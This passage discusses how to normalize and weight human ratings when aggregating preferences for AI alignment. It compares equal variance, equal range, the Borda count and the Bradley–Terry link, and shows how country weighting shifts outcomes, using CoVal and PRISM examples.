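Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for rescaling to equal variance. They mainly discuss how to weigh conflicting moral theories, but apply the same reasoning to people. Someone who rates every response the same has no influence on which one wins, so a person's influence can be measured by the distance from their ratings to the nearest set of identical ratings. For ratings of 95, 90 and 85, that set is 90, 90 and 90. If the distance is Euclidean, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance.

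Other measures of distance lead to other rules, including equal range, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add a second argument, based on voting power. They ask how much a small increase in one party's weight would improve the expected result by that party's own standards, and show that only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every party. They draw their conclusion tentatively.

They object to equal range mainly because it uses only each person's highest and lowest ratings. Suppose one person rates five responses 0 and five 100, while another rates one response 0, one 100, four 45 and four 55. Both already use the full range, so stretching their ratings changes nothing. If the first person prefers one response to another by 100 points and the second by 10, the first person's preference counts 10 times as much. Equal variance lowers this to about 4.6 times. The second person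 still has less influence on ordinary choices, because some of their influence goes to the two extreme responses.

The rank rule, also called the Borda count, ignores how far apart a person's ratings are. With three responses, each person gives 2 points to their favorite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Developers who train on comparisons may be using this rule without having chosen it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which gives the same order as the Borda count. This holds exactly when there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give each response any reward.

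In the next example, two people barely prefer the brief response to the balanced one, and a third strongly prefers the balanced one.

| | Brief | Balanced | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two people | 90 | 88 | 40 |
| Third person | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| Sum of raw ratings | 210 | 266 | 100 |
| Sum after equal range | 2.14 | 2.92 | 0 |
| Sum after equal variance | +0.96 | +2.73 | −3.69 |
| Borda points | 5 | 4 | 0 |

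Only the Borda count picks the brief response, because it counts a 2-point preference the same as a 60-point one. But this also means that nobody can gain influence by using a wider part of the scale, and that the result doesn't depend on whether the steps on the scale are equal.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring responses that many people find acceptable. This can produce sensible compromises, but critics object that it can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

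The rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose three people prefer a cautious response to a direct one and two prefer the direct one, so the cautious response wins. If the developer adds a slightly worse paraphrase of the direct response, the first three rank it last and the other two rank it second. The direct response now wins with 7 points to the cautious one's 6. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. The original CoVal study reduced the risk by generating responses that represented different points of view.

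None of these rules prevents strategic answers. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, people can sometimes gain by lying under any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one party decide everything. For example, under equal range, someone can rate their favorite 100 and everything else 0, which exaggerates how much they prefer it to their second choice.

### When strong feeling is real

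All three rules can give too little weight to people who care more. CoVal asked participants how much they cared about each criterion, so a person who often answers ±10 may simply be following the instructions. Someone who has faced discrimination in hiring may have good reason to give larger numbers than others do to criteria about sexist stereotypes, but rescaling would treat those ratings as a habit of choosing large numbers.

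High ratings don't always reflect strong feelings, though. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found a chatbot response that merely echoed the user and received ratings of 91 and 50. They interpret the 91 as a sign of confusion or inattention. If the ratings are left raw, a mistaken 91 has as much influence as a sincere one.

Rescaling can erase real differences in how strongly people feel, and whether that is a decisive objection depends on why a developer rescales. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons. The developer may believe that equal rescaled ratings reflect equally strong feelings, in which case evidence to the contrary would refute the method. The developer may instead accept that some people care more but consider it unfair for them to dominate, much as elections give everyone one vote. Or the developer may think that nobody can compare the strength of different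 people's feelings, but that a decision still requires a common scale. The last two reasons make normalization a rule of fairness, so a developer who relies on them shouldn't present the result as a more accurate measurement.

A compromise is to equalize people's influence over the whole study instead of for each prompt. Suppose a participant rates the criteria for a question about tax between −2 and +2 and those for a question about abortion between −10 and +10. Normalizing each prompt separately would remove this difference in strength, while normalizing all the person's ratings together keeps it, so the person has more influence on abortion and less on tax. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor this approach for the same reason. They also show that normalizing each decision separately can lead to circular choices, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

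The broader approach suits CoVal because someone who completed 20 prompts rated up to 120 shared criteria, which is enough to get a fairly stable estimate of how large their ratings usually are. But it still can't distinguish a person who cares strongly about every prompt from one who habitually chooses large numbers.

### Weighting countries

A developer who combines ratings from several countries has to make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 people in three countries rate a cautious response and a direct one. On average, the 600 participants in the first country prefer the cautious response by 5 points, the 200 in the second prefer it by 4 points, and the 200 in the third prefer the direct response by 12 points.

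| Method | Average lead of the cautious response | Winner | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everyone | +1.4 points | Cautious | Which response do the participants rate higher on average? |
| Give each country equal weight | −1 point | Direct | Which response has the higher average across countries? |
| Normalize within each country, then give each equal weight | +0.67 standard deviations | Cautious | Which response do countries favor, if each has an equal say? |

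Pooling lets the country with the largest sample dominate, and that sample may be largest only because recruitment was easy there. Weighting countries equally removes that advantage but gives more influence to countries where people use more of the scale. In the last row, the developer turns each country's two averages into z-scores, so every country has the same influence and the cautious response wins by two countries to one. Using z-scores is reasonable if the 12-point gap comes from a habit of using extreme numbers. If people in the third country really object strongly to the cautious response, z-scores hide a serious disagreement.

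A developer who wants to represent the people of all three countries would need a fourth method, which weights each country by its population. The developer would still have to choose between raw and rescaled ratings.

In CoVal, these choices would greatly change how much each participant counts. Of the 1,012 people, 362 lived in the US, 38 in India and 10 in Japan. Weighting countries equally would make one participant in Japan count as much as 36 in the US, while weighting them by population would make one in India count as much as about 40 in the US. A few people's rating habits could then be mistaken for the opinion of a whole country. Everyone also had to read English, so the participants from India and Japan were probably not typical of their countries.

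The ten participants from Japan each saw at most 20 prompts, so together they could have rated the criteria for only about a fifth of the 986 prompts. For most prompts, then, no weighting could bring in a view from Japan. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found that most datasets for evaluating AI safety do not report geographic or cultural information about their raters, so developers can't check those datasets for similar gaps.

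OpenAI suggests that future work could define several default behaviors, each reflecting different values. A separate default for each country would remove the need to weigh countries against one another, but a developer would still have to decide how much each person's ratings count within a country.
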